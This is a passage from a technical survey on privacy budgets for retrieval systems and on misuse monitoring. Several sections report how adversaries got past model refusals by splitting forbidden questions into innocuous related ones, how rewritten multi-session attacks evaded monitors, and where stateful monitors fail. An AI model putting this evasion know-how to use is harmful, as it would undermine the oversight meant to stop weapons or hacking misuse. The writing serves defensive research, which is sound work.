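Adding the epsilons works for both tools, but putting them into the more careful formula as they arise does not, because users can change what they do next in response to lucky answers. Rogers and colleagues also proved that an odometer sometimes has to give a looser limit than a filter. An odometer's limit has to hold whenever the user stops, while a filter only has to enforce one limit that the operator chose beforehand.

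Later work made filters efficient enough for practical use. Whitehouse and colleagues' filter allows another answer as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½Σε² ≤ the total budget

with that answer included in the sums. With a budget of 10, a delta of one in a million and an epsilon of 0.1 per answer, it allows 270 answers, compared with 100 if the operator simply adds the epsilons. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) extends filters to interactions that run at the same time, as a chatbot's conversations do.

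More precise accounting helps an operator only up to a point. Exact methods track the full range of privacy losses that each answer might cause, instead of one number. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a filter compares the exact running total of these losses with the budget, a user who chooses questions based on earlier answers can sometimes exceed the budget. The filter is safe for every budget only if all combinations of the permitted questions can be ranked from least to most revealing, which is rarely true in practice. For the usual epsilon and delta budgets, the excess is at most a factor that grows slowly, with powers of logarithms. Filters that use simpler measures, including pure epsilon, don't have this problem.

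### A separate budget for each record

A single budget for the whole database can be wasteful, because most questions have little to do with most people. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) instead gives each record its own budget. The filter estimates how much each record could affect the next answer, subtracts that amount from the record's budget, and stops using the record once its budget runs out.

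One of their examples is a platform that counts how many users take part in various activities. If each person takes part in only a few, the platform can publish any number of counts with a fixed amount of noise. If people take part in more, the privacy guarantee still holds, but the counts become inaccurate as the filter drops more people. The operator also has to keep each person's remaining budget secret, because the amount used depends on their data, and a low remaining budget could reveal that they had taken part in many activities.

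### Three ways to protect a document collection

Separate budgets suit retrieval-augmented generation because each question usually concerns only a few documents. Zhang divides private versions of this setup into three designs. The table shows each design's guarantee for one document if the operator starts with an epsilon of 10 and the second design lets each document count towards one answer.

| Design | Epsilon after 1 answer | Epsilon after 100 answers | What later questions lose |
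|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in each answer | 10 | 1,000 | Nothing |
| A budget for each document | 10 | 10 | Documents that earlier questions used up |
| One private copy of the collection | 10 | 10 | Any detail missing from the copy |

DPSparseVoteRAG, which Koga and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the first design. It splits the retrieved documents into groups at random, and the model predicts the next word of the answer once from each group and once without any documents. If a noisy count shows that enough of the group predictions match the one made without documents, the system uses that word. Otherwise, it chooses a word at random, favouring those with the most votes. One document can change only one group's vote, so it has a limited effect on the answer.

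*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this method that picks a word with v votes with probability proportional to e^(εv/2). Suppose 30 of 50 groups vote for "flu", the other 20 vote for "cold", and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words. With an epsilon of 1 for this choice, the system picks "flu" 97.8% of the time. With an epsilon of 0.5, it picks "flu" only 3.5% of the time and usually picks one of the 49,998 words that nobody voted for. This helps explain why private text generation needs such a large epsilon.

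The check for agreement uses as much of the privacy budget as the choice, so a word that needs an epsilon of 1 for the choice uses 2 in total. An answer with an epsilon of 10 can therefore include only five such words, and it ends after the fifth. Words that the model would have chosen without the documents don't count towards this limit. According to Zhang, DPSparseVoteRAG usually needs an epsilon of at least 10 per answer to do better than a model with no documents. A newer system that releases private keywords and writes the answer from them needs about 2.

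The third design makes a private synthetic copy of the documents before anyone asks a question. DP-SynRAG, for example, groups similar documents and has a model write new text from each group, with enough randomness to limit the effect of any one document. Every later answer is post-processing of this synthetic text, so epsilon stays the same however many questions users ask.

The DP-SynRAG paper reports an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 0.001. That delta is large for a big collection. A system that published each document in full with a probability of one in 1,000 would meet the same guarantee while publishing about 200 documents from a collection of 200,000.

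A private copy may also lose the facts that users need. Wu and colleagues tested a different method of making one, Private Evolution. It often did worse than a model with no documents, even with an epsilon of 200. On one set of questions, raising epsilon from 10 to 200 made the copy more similar to the originals overall but the answers less accurate.

### MURAG and MURAG-ADA

Wu and colleagues developed two systems that give each document its own budget. The simpler one, MURAG, starts each document with a budget of M × ε, where ε is the cost of one answer and M is the number of answers that the document may count towards. For each question, MURAG follows these steps:

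1. It leaves out every document whose remaining budget is less than ε.
2. It scores the other documents for relevance and keeps those above a fixed threshold.
3. It passes the k highest-scoring documents to the voting method, which writes the answer.
4. It deducts ε from every document above the threshold, including any that were not among the top k.

Suppose M is 1, k is 2 and the threshold is 80. Documents A, B, C and D score 91, 88, 83 and 60 for the first question. MURAG answers from A and B, but it also retires C, which passed the threshold without being used. Only D is left for the next question on the same subject.

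The threshold has to be the same for every question, because MURAG deducts only from the privacy budgets of documents that score above it. Whether a document passes then depends only on its own score and remaining budget, and a document that doesn't pass can't affect the answer. If MURAG took the 50 best documents instead, removing one would let another in, so even documents outside the top 50 could affect the answer.

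But a fixed threshold can be too low for some questions, and MURAG then retires many documents that it doesn't use. MURAG-ADA therefore uses part of the budget to choose a threshold for each question. It sorts the scores into narrow bands and counts the available documents in each band, starting with the most relevant and adding noise to every count. It stops when the running total reaches k. Each document is in only one band, so it affects only one count. MURAG-ADA charges all the documents in the bands it has counted, and only those, first for the threshold and then for the answer.

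The researchers tested both systems with three small language models, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B. They used 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 400 linked questions from MQuAKE. The documents for all three sets were about 20 million Wikipedia passages. A further test with Mistral-7B used 100 patient questions and about 200,000 patient-doctor conversations from the ChatDoctor dataset. Each document could count towards only one answer.

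With a total epsilon of 10, MURAG and MURAG-ADA were both more accurate than a model without documents in most tests on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Adding noise to each answer separately required a total epsilon of more than 1,000 to reach similar accuracy. MURAG gave better answers than MURAG-ADA on these two datasets, where few questions needed the same documents, but MURAG-ADA did much better on MQuAKE. MURAG also beat the model without documents on the medical questions.

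The table shows the share of retrieved documents that were truly among the 50 most relevant to the question.

| Threshold | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (MURAG) | 78.8% | 72.2% | 17.6% |
| Chosen with noise (MURAG-ADA) | 92.6% | 94.6% | 40.7% |
| Chosen without noise | 99.4% | 99.6% | 43.5% |

Even without noise, the figure for MQuAKE is only 43.5%, mainly because earlier questions have already used up the relevant documents. Allowing each document to count towards five answers improved both retrieval and accuracy but made the total epsilon five times as large.

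Zhang, who also worked on MURAG, calculates how quickly documents disappear when each can be used only once. If 1% of questions retrieve a particular document, it has an even chance of still being available after about 70 questions. If a quarter of questions retrieve it, it will probably be gone after three. Tests that use general-knowledge questions on unrelated subjects therefore make this design look better than it would in a hospital, where doctors ask several questions about the same patient. An average can hide the decline in accuracy, so Zhang recommends reporting accuracy at each point in the series of questions.

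Storing old answers would help with repeated questions. These answers are already private, so the system can reuse them without using more of any document's privacy budget.

### What an epsilon of 10 shows

Wu and colleagues also attacked the medical system to find out whether a given conversation was in its collection, asking 30 questions about each conversation. Without protection, the attack could tell a conversation in the collection from one outside it about 60% of the time. It did no better than chance when the system used MURAG or MURAG-ADA.

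This is evidence that the noise works against one attack, but the guarantee itself is much weaker. Zhang shows that an epsilon of 10 would allow an attack to pick the right document up to 99.995% of the time, compared with 73% at an epsilon of 1. The two groups of conversations may also have differed in content, in which case an attack could tell some of them apart without learning anything from the system.

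Three of the five systems in Zhang's survey use an epsilon of about 10 as their main setting. Zhang found no justification for this figure based on real use, and concludes that researchers chose it because the methods start to be useful at that value.

### Documents, people and sources

All five systems protect individual documents, but patients and employees need protection across all the documents about them. If a patient has twenty records, each with an epsilon of 10, the general guarantee for the patient weakens to an epsilon of 200. Removing one record can change the odds of a given output by a factor of up to e^10, so removing all twenty can change them by up to e^200.

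Delta grows even faster. With a delta of 0.0001 per document and an epsilon of 10, the combined delta for a person with two documents is about 2.2. A delta of 1 or more guarantees nothing, since no probability can exceed 1.

These are worst-case figures, and a particular system may protect the patient better. The operator could also give each person one budget, but it would need to know whose data each document contains, which is hard to determine for emails or meeting notes that mention several people. Merging a patient's records into one document would work, but it changes what the system retrieves. Dividing an epsilon of 10 among the twenty records would leave 0.5 for each, well below the level at which the voting and keyword methods become useful.

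The guarantee also covers only what the operator counted as output. Many chatbots show the documents behind an answer so that users can check it, and this breaks the guarantee. A chatbot has zero probability of showing a document that isn't in its collection. Under the inequality, the probability of showing that document when it is in the collection can then be at most e^ε × 0 + δ, which is δ. A chatbot that always shows its sources therefore needs a δ of 1. Showing a random selection of real documents doesn't help, because the chance of showing any one of them still can't exceed δ.

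Relevance scores can also reveal whether a record is in the collection. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) adds noise to the whole list of scores and then adjusts any that fall outside the possible range. The adjustment is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss. But the guarantee covers a single release, and the privacy loss adds up if the system publishes scores for every question.

### Questions about one person

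Like Urania's summaries, these private answers suit facts that many documents support, but not the four questions about the employee who complained. If only one document says which department the employee works in, the right department gets one vote out of 50. With an epsilon of 1 for the choice, the right department is then only 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as a word with no votes.

The chatbot would therefore protect the employee by failing to answer, and a manager with a good reason to ask would get no answer either. If M were 1, MURAG would also retire the complaint file after the first question, even if the four questions came from different accounts, because the budget is set per document.

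### A ledger for answers that must use private text

Sometimes an answer has to depend on one private document. For example, a user may want help with a bank statement without showing it to the company that runs the language model. In one common arrangement, a small model on the user's computer reads the statement, a larger model in the cloud receives only the question, and the two models write the answer together.

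Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer-Only Disclosure* that the messages between a local model and a cloud model can leak more than the final answer does. In some systems, the local model drafts a few words and the cloud model accepts or replaces them. If the local model writes that the balance is $12,480 and the cloud model replaces this with a remark that the answer depends on the balance, the final answer doesn't contain the figure, but the cloud has already received it. The researchers hid six-digit codes in documents and asked for them. The full code never appeared in an answer, but it reached the cloud in rejected drafts in 5 of 48 sessions, all of which a per-response filter on the answers would have missed.

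Their system, ADLER, sends the cloud only the question and the answer so far. The cloud model proposes the next words with their probabilities. The user's computer adjusts those probabilities using the private document and chooses each word itself. When its choice differs from the cloud model's, it sends back the answer so far for the cloud model to continue.

The answer can still reveal private information, so ADLER keeps a *leakage ledger*. If p is the probability of a word according to the cloud's reply, and q is its probability after the adjustment, the charge for that position in the answer is

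the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all possible words

The budget's unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If the cloud gives all ten digits equal probability and the private document determines the right one, writing that digit uses ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A random six-digit code uses 13.8 nats. Changing the odds of "yes" and "no" from even to 90:10 uses only 0.37. Once the answer has used up its budget, ADLER stops adjusting the probabilities and follows the cloud's replies.

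ADLER compares the answer with what the cloud's replies would have produced without the document, so this isn't differential privacy in the usual sense, which would compare two versions of the document. The guarantee protects the document's owner against the company that runs the cloud model, and it doesn't cover the timing of messages or anything the user agreed to send.

The ledger also limits the cloud's chance of guessing a secret. If there are m equally likely secrets and the cloud guesses correctly with probability r, then

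r ln(rm) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − 1/m)) ≤ the total budget in nats

The budgets of separate answers about the same document add up. The table applies the formula to a six-digit code, with a budget of 4 nats per answer.

| Answers | Total budget | Highest possible chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nats | 34% |
| 2 | 8 nats | 63% |
| 3 | 12 nats | 89% |
| 4 | 16 nats | No limit |

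Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger for each document instead of starting a new one for every answer. Even the limit for one answer is weak compared with a blind guess, which is right only once in a million. Keeping the chance of a correct guess to one in 1,000 would require a total budget of 0.006 nats. In their tests, the code never appeared in an answer with a budget of 4 or 16 nats, but at 16 nats the ledger guarantees nothing about the code.

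To measure the loss in accuracy, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and hid every number from the cloud. The cloud model had 7 billion parameters and the local one had 0.5 billion. Small models often give the right answer in the wrong format, so the table includes a more lenient score.

| Method | Right, in the required format | Right, in any common format |
|---|---|---|
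| Cloud model without the numbers | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Local model alone | 10.6% | 41.0% |
| ADLER, 16 nats per answer | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| ADLER, 32 nats | 6% | 7% |
| ADLER, 64 nats | 49% | 53% |
| ADLER, no limit | 76.9% | 83.4% |
| Program written by the cloud model | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Cloud model with the full problem | 87.0% | 91.8% |

With no limit, ADLER came close to the accuracy of sending everything to the cloud, but it used an average of 72 nats per answer. When limited to 16 or 32 nats, it did worse than the local model alone, which sends nothing to the cloud. Every answer produced without a limit used more than 16 nats, partly because a worked solution repeats the private numbers.

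The program is the better choice for most people who want to keep the numbers private. The cloud model writes it with a placeholder for each number, and the user's computer fills in the real numbers and runs it offline. The numbers never reach the cloud, and the program is more accurate than ADLER is with a budget of 64 nats.

Programs like this don't help with questions about the contents of a document. On two sets of such questions, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue, accuracy with a budget of 16 nats was often close to accuracy with no limit. But even with no limit, ADLER was never clearly better on these sets than both the local model alone and the cloud model without the private document. It beat both only on a third set, HotpotQA, whose test questions the researchers had looked at while developing the system.

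## When the danger is assembled knowledge and not a personal record

Some dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon or break into a network, consists of general facts, each of which may have honest uses in medicine, engineering or security. There is no private dataset to protect, but Glukhov and colleagues borrowed from privacy research the idea of measuring how much a set of answers teaches someone and limiting the total.

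### Measuring what an adversary learns

Their inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question. Let p₀ be the adversary's confidence in the right answer beforehand, and p₁ the confidence after reading all the model's replies. The *impermissible information leakage* is

p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

Suppose a forbidden question has four possible answers and the adversary is guessing, so p₀ is 25%. If the replies raise this to 59%, the leakage is about 0.5. If they make the adversary certain, the leakage is ln 4, or about 1.39. Multiplying by p₁ stops trivial gains in confidence from counting heavily. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% multiplies confidence by nine, as does going from 10% to 90%, but the leakage is 0.02 for the first and 1.98 for the second.

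Glukhov and colleagues tried the formula on 99 multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that a filter flagged when asked directly. Their simulated adversary learned more by asking related questions than by using a standard jailbreak (a way to get a model to break its rules), and it set off the filter less often. In one of the four comparisons, the difference in leakage could easily have been due to chance.

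### A limit that needs no memory

Glukhov and colleagues then require a defence to keep the average leakage over any k questions below a set limit, which it may do by altering or withholding replies. The limit must hold for every set of starting beliefs that the operator thinks an adversary might have.

Their theorem on how leakage adds up shows when a defence can do this one reply at a time. If no single reply leaks more than b on average, the total over k replies is at most

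k × b + D

where D measures how much the replies depend on one another once the true answer is fixed. D is zero if the truth fully determines each reply, or if any randomness in the replies is independent. When D is zero, an operator who wants a total of at most L can hold each reply to L/k and keep no record of earlier ones. In this sense a per-response filter can limit a combined harm.

The theorem needs a correction, however. Glukhov and colleagues count only the adversary's growing confidence in forbidden answers, but the last step of their proof sums over all possible answers. Suppose three answers are equally likely and only the first is dangerous. One reply reveals whether the second is right, and another reveals whether the third is. Each reply leaks 0.135 on average, but together they leak 0.366, more than twice as much, even though D is zero. The bound does hold for the standard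 measure, *mutual information*, which counts what the adversary learns about all three answers. By that measure, each reply leaks 0.637 and the two together leak 1.099, below the limit of 1.273. An operator who relies on the theorem therefore has to restrict harmless information about the question too.

### What honest users lose

Glukhov and colleagues describe a *randomised response* mechanism to illustrate how a defence could meet the limit. It gives the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns a blank. The adversary learns nothing from a blank, because whether one appears depends on chance and not on the content. If the most revealing reply would leak m on average, setting t to b/m reduces the leakage to b.

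Suppose the most revealing reply would leak 0.5, the operator wants the total over 20 replies to stay at 0.5, and D is zero. Each reply may then leak 0.5/20 = 0.025, so the mechanism can release the most revealing reply with probability 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. On average, it releases one reply in 20. The limit applies only to the average, and the adversary has a 26% chance of receiving two or more of the 20.

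Honest users also get each real reply with only probability t. If a real reply is worth u to them and a blank is worth nothing, the expected value of asking is t × u, so at t = 0.05 they lose 95% of the benefit. Someone who needs three particular replies has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting them all on the first attempt. If the operator plans for 40 questions instead of 20, the release probability halves.

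A cleverer mechanism might waste less, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every possible mechanism. An honest user can learn at most the sum of three amounts:

- the leakage allowed for one reply
- whatever would still be uncertain about the user's own question after learning the answer to the forbidden one
- what the reply reveals about harmless answers to the forbidden question

If a toxicologist and a poisoner need the same fact, a mechanism must either release it to both or withhold it from both. *BioTIER* (2026) describes how developers make this choice in practice. Some refuse broad categories of biology, while others allow more and may release the information most useful for misuse.

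### What the operator would have to know

The mechanism depends on m, the leakage of the most revealing reply, and m depends on what the adversary already believes. A reply that makes a guesser certain leaks 1.39, but only 0.11 if the person was already 90% sure. To find m, the operator would have to consider every plausible set of beliefs and every possible prompt, and nobody knows how to calculate that for ordinary text. If the operator's estimate of m is half the true value, the mechanism leaks twice as much as intended.

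The operator also has to choose k, and the guarantee does not cover any further questions, including those from a second, unlinked account. The theorem assumes that the adversary chooses all the questions in advance, but in the experiments the simulated adversary chose its second batch after reading the replies to the first.

An operator could spare most users by applying the mechanism only to questions near a dangerous subject. But a program would then have to recognise those questions, which can look harmless. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing the drawbacks of a memoryless defence than for designing one.

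### Why differential privacy does not transfer

Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety will follow privacy research, which moved from removing names to limiting what all the answers reveal together. As in differential privacy, losses add up across answers, but differential privacy's guarantee does not carry over to AI safety.

Differential privacy compares a database that includes one person's record with one that leaves it out. General knowledge has no such record to remove. The melting point of a metal appears in thousands of documents, so deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, and a system with very strong differential privacy for each document could still state it. Private retrieval systems that choose each word by a vote across groups of documents work best for this kind of fact. To hide it, the operator would have to treat all the documents that state it as a single unit,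 which would hide it from everyone.

Random noise is also less useful here, because a doctor can't work with a dose that is wrong at random the way a statistician can work with a count that is off by three. The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever the reader already knows, whereas leakage about a forbidden question depends entirely on what the adversary knew beforehand.

A firm can stop using its complaint file once the file's privacy budget runs out, but it can't withdraw a fact that is in libraries and in other companies' models. Limiting one model's answers therefore helps only if that model can provide information the adversary can't easily get elsewhere.

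### Measuring how much a model adds

Most tests of dangerous biological knowledge ask a model one question at a time. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), these tests probably underestimate the risk from help given over a longer interaction. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built a test for help spread over many requests. Their adversary has a weak model with no safeguards and can also send questions to a strong model that refuses harmful ones. The test measures *misuse uplift*, which is the share of harmful tasks the adversary completes with the strong model's help minus the share the weak model completes alone.

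To measure this, the researchers needed questions that weak models couldn't answer and safe models wouldn't. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of candidates and kept those that met three conditions:

- Several capable models, willing to answer, agreed on the answer.
- Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused the question.
- Weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

About 1% of the candidate questions passed, which left 50 about biology. The researchers also made 15 about cybersecurity. They relied on agreement between models instead of an expert's check, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

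Brown and colleagues also found that the two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the earlier dataset that Glukhov and colleagues had drawn from. This weakens Glukhov and colleagues' experiment as evidence about getting past refusals, although they used only questions that their filter flagged.

On the new biology questions, the weak model alone did little better than guessing, and GPT-5 answered only about 1% correctly when asked directly because it refused almost all of them. When the weak model could send GPT-5 a series of related questions, it answered about half of the biology questions correctly. The improvement was smaller on the cybersecurity questions.

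The gain from outside help also depended on which model the adversary started with. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, so blocking GPT-5's answers would not have hindered an adversary who had Qwen3-235B. With help from Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-235B scored 85%.

### A buffer for each user

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could detect this misuse. They scored monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A standard filter, Llama Guard, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on single prompts from spread-out misuse. After training on examples of each, it scored 0.89 on jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on single prompts from spread-out misuse.

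The researchers' stateful monitor keeps a buffer of up to 30 prompts per user from all their sessions. It keeps the most suspicious prompts instead of the most recent, since a busy user's recent prompts may all be harmless. A model then evaluates each user based on these prompts.

| What the monitor reads | Trained Llama Guard (8 billion parameters) | Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
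| One prompt | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| The user's most suspicious prompts | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The buffer helped the larger model much more. Patil and colleagues found something similar when agents kept their own histories, which helped GPT-5 but not a weaker model.

False alarms remained the main problem. With the monitor set to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13 to 19% of the buffer's alarms were correct. The single-prompt monitor did much worse when harmful prompts made up 1% or less of a harmful user's traffic, with fewer than 2% of its alarms correct.

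The buffer also relies on a per-prompt score to select which prompts to keep. This works if harmful prompts look at least slightly more suspicious than most others. A series of prompts that all look completely ordinary might never enter the buffer.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Results from 2026 look better, partly because the tests involve agents that carry out tasks. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic conversations. In some conversations, a user leads an agent towards a harmful goal through innocuous-looking steps. They marked a *harm window* in each harmful conversation, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until the action that achieves the goal. Flagging a conversation before this window may interrupt harmless work, and flagging it afterwards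 is too late to prevent that action.

The table shows results for one monitoring model, Gemma 4, on these step-by-step attacks. The last two columns show results when false alarms are limited to at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Attacks flagged | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
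| Reads the conversation and judges the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extracts relevant quotes, then judges them | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

History clearly helped, but the monitor without it still flagged over three-quarters of the attacks. This is probably because the agent eventually does something harmful itself, such as sending a fraudulent email, and that action appears in a single message. A person who only collects facts and acts on them elsewhere never produces such a message.

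Most badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps. Monitors also reacted to harmful requests that the agent then refused. Most monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high for a public service. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught 95.6% of attacks would correctly flag about 96 conversations in 100,000 and wrongly flag about 9,990. Pramod and colleagues also warn that their results don't show how well a monitor would work against someone trying to evade it.

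A monitor can raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary work than on difficult harmless conversations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The classifier updates a summary of the conversation with every token, so its score also reflects earlier messages. The researchers compared it with a language model, Kimi K3, that read the text, and set both to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. In a test of agents misused for hacking, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. At the same setting, the classifier flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

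The researchers also replayed recorded attacks that had got past the model's own safeguards. The classifier reduced the share of all attack attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%, but 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour still got through at least once. The attacking program had received no feedback from the classifier, so an attacker who could adapt to it might do better.

These are strong results for harm that becomes visible during a conversation. But detection declined in longer conversations for every method tested, and the classifier does not link separate conversations.

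### When no single session looks harmful

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested monitors on 26 attacks spread over several sessions and 28 harmless scenarios, half of them designed to look suspicious. In a second version, another model rewrote parts of the attacks to make individual sessions look harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the judging in all three set-ups.

| What the monitor reads | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms |
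|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| All messages from all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

Reading everything didn't solve the problem, even though the messages fitted easily within the model's input limit. The monitor that read everything missed six of the rewritten attacks that the session-by-session monitor caught, probably because a few suspicious messages were lost among many ordinary ones. Selecting messages worked better, as it did for Brown and colleagues' buffer. However, the monitor that read selected messages also had its own instructions, which may explain part of its advantage. The ranking is tentative because the test is small and uses one family of models as judges, and its author works for a security company.

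All three monitors started with sessions that the researcher had already grouped. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes the harder case, in which the monitor has to find related requests among everyone's traffic. Its monitor still outperformed a standard one when there were 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, but it caught only 65.8% of campaigns, compared with 55% for the standard monitor at the same false-alarm rate.

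## Budgets tied to accounts and budgets tied to records

Any rule that adds up answers must specify which answers count toward the same total. Most monitors for ordinary text keep one total for each conversation or account. Brown and colleagues' buffer, for example, holds each user's most suspicious prompts. Database researchers had made the same choice by 1979, when Dobkin and colleagues wrote that the decision on a query depends partly on what information the user has already received from the database. This assumes that the database can identify the user.

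An operator can instead keep a total for each record. Wu and colleagues do this in MURAG, which stops using a document once that document's budget runs out, no matter who asked the questions.

### Ten accounts and one patient file

Suppose a hospital lets outside researchers ask a chatbot for statistics about its patients. One patient has a rare disease, so her file counts towards many of the answers. The chatbot adds noise to every answer, and each answer that uses the file has an epsilon of 0.1. The hospital could set a total epsilon budget of 1 for each account or for the file. The table shows what happens under each option if someone at an insurance company opens ten accounts and asks as many questions about the disease as possible.

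| | Budget of 1 for each account | Budget of 1 for the file |
|---|---|---|
| Answers using the file, one account | 10 | 10 |
| Answers using the file, all ten accounts | 100 | 10 |
| Total epsilon for the patient | 10 | 1 |
| Largest possible change in the odds | 22,000 times | 2.7 times |
| Answers using the file left for an eleventh account | 10 | 0 |

If each account has its own budget, one person can collect 100 answers through several accounts without any account exceeding its limit. Ten honest researchers who compared notes would have the same 100 answers. If the budget applies to the file instead, the number of accounts makes no difference, and the hospital doesn't need to know who is asking.

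The total of 10 comes from adding the epsilons, but a more careful calculation can give a lower figure. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, studied services in which many accounts search the same documents and the operator adds fresh noise from a bell curve to the relevance scores. If each of k accounts has an epsilon of ε, their pooled answers have an epsilon of about √k × ε, because fresh noise averages out. With an epsilon of 1 per account, this gives 3.16 for ten accounts and 7.07 for fifty. A smaller term in the formula raises these figures to about 3.5 and 8.9 if each account asks many questions.

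Burnat's result applies to accounts that can all search the same documents, such as those of colleagues at one firm. It covers the choice of documents but not the text that a model writes from them. Burnat proposes that operators declare the largest group of accounts they want to guard against and have an auditor certify the epsilon for a group of that size. An operator that declared ten accounts would have to advertise an epsilon of more than 3 instead of 1. The certificate does not cover larger groups, and Burnat acknowledges that a group trying to hide may distort the estimate of its size.

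### Telling people apart

Account budgets would work better if the operator knew which accounts belonged to the same person, but this is hard to find out. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many, is always possible in a large network unless a trusted authority vouches for each identity, or unless everyone has nearly the same resources and the whole network checks identities at the same moment.

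Without an authority to verify identities, two strangers can prove they are different people only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A network could, for instance, make each newcomer solve a hard computing puzzle within a time limit. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so someone with 1,000 times as much computing power as that computer can pass as 1,000 people. If newcomers can solve their puzzles at different times, even a weak computer can create any number of identities, one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much, because a large enough group of false members can vouch for any number of others.

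A company that runs a chatbot can certify users' identities itself or rely on an authority that issues passports or phone numbers. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. In practice, someone has to check each person by hand or face to face, which is expensive, and the certifying authority has to find and cancel stolen identities. Even perfect certification would not stop ten real people from pooling their answers.

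### Noise that accounts share

When releasing tables of counts, an operator can limit what a group learns without knowing who is in the group. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) describes a database for analysts with different levels of trust, such as a company's own staff and outside researchers. If all the analysts pool their answers, the total epsilon is at least the largest individual epsilon and at most the sum of them all. The system keeps the total low by making one noisy copy of each table and adding more noise to it for each analyst.

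Suppose the noise in the shared copy has a standard deviation of 3 and each analyst's extra noise has one of 4. Each analyst then receives a count whose noise has a standard deviation of 5, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. The table compares the noise left after a group averages its counts with what would be left if the system drew separate noise of 5 for everyone.

| Analysts who pool their counts | Shared copy plus extra noise | Separate noise for each analyst |
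|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Analysts can't remove the noise in the shared copy, no matter how many join in. The method suits statistics that many people want, but an operator can't add numerical noise to a prose answer in the same way.

### When one user exhausts a record

A budget tied to the data protects the patient, but it lets one user use up everyone's share. In the hospital example, the insurer's first account alone can use up the budget for a patient's file. If the insurer asks about every patient with the disease, the next researcher to study the disease gets statistics that leave all of those patients out. Zhang and He similarly warn that an outside analyst who asks first can leave none of the budget for the company's own staff.

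*But Can You Use It?* (2024), a set of design recommendations for interactive private databases, concludes that a system with a fixed budget will eventually become useless unless it receives new data. The system's operator also has to divide the budget before knowing what people will ask, so some questions may use far more of it than necessary.

Someone could also exhaust a budget on purpose. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in a draft web standard for measuring advertising. Under the standard, browsers send reports that are combined into noisy totals of how many people bought a product after seeing it advertised. Each browser keeps its privacy budgets on the user's device. In one of the paper's examples, each website has a budget of 0.5 and all websites together have a budget of 4. Anyone can register a website, so eight fake ones could use up the shared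 budget during a single visit, and honest shops would then receive empty reports.

Tholoniat and colleagues' solution limits how much of the shared budget each site can use and how many new sites can start using it after one user action, such as a click. They suggest a limit of two or three sites per action. An attacker then needs many real actions by many real people, and registering more domain names is not enough. The draft standard has adopted this method. The method relies on a pattern specific to advertising, in which a person sees an advertisement on one site and buys something on another. Questions to a chatbot have no obvious equivalent, because a program can send them as easily as a person can.

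The standard also gives each period's data, for example each week's, a separate budget that never refills. A hospital could likewise give new records their own budget. If it instead refilled the patient's budget of 1 every month, her total could reach 12 within a year.

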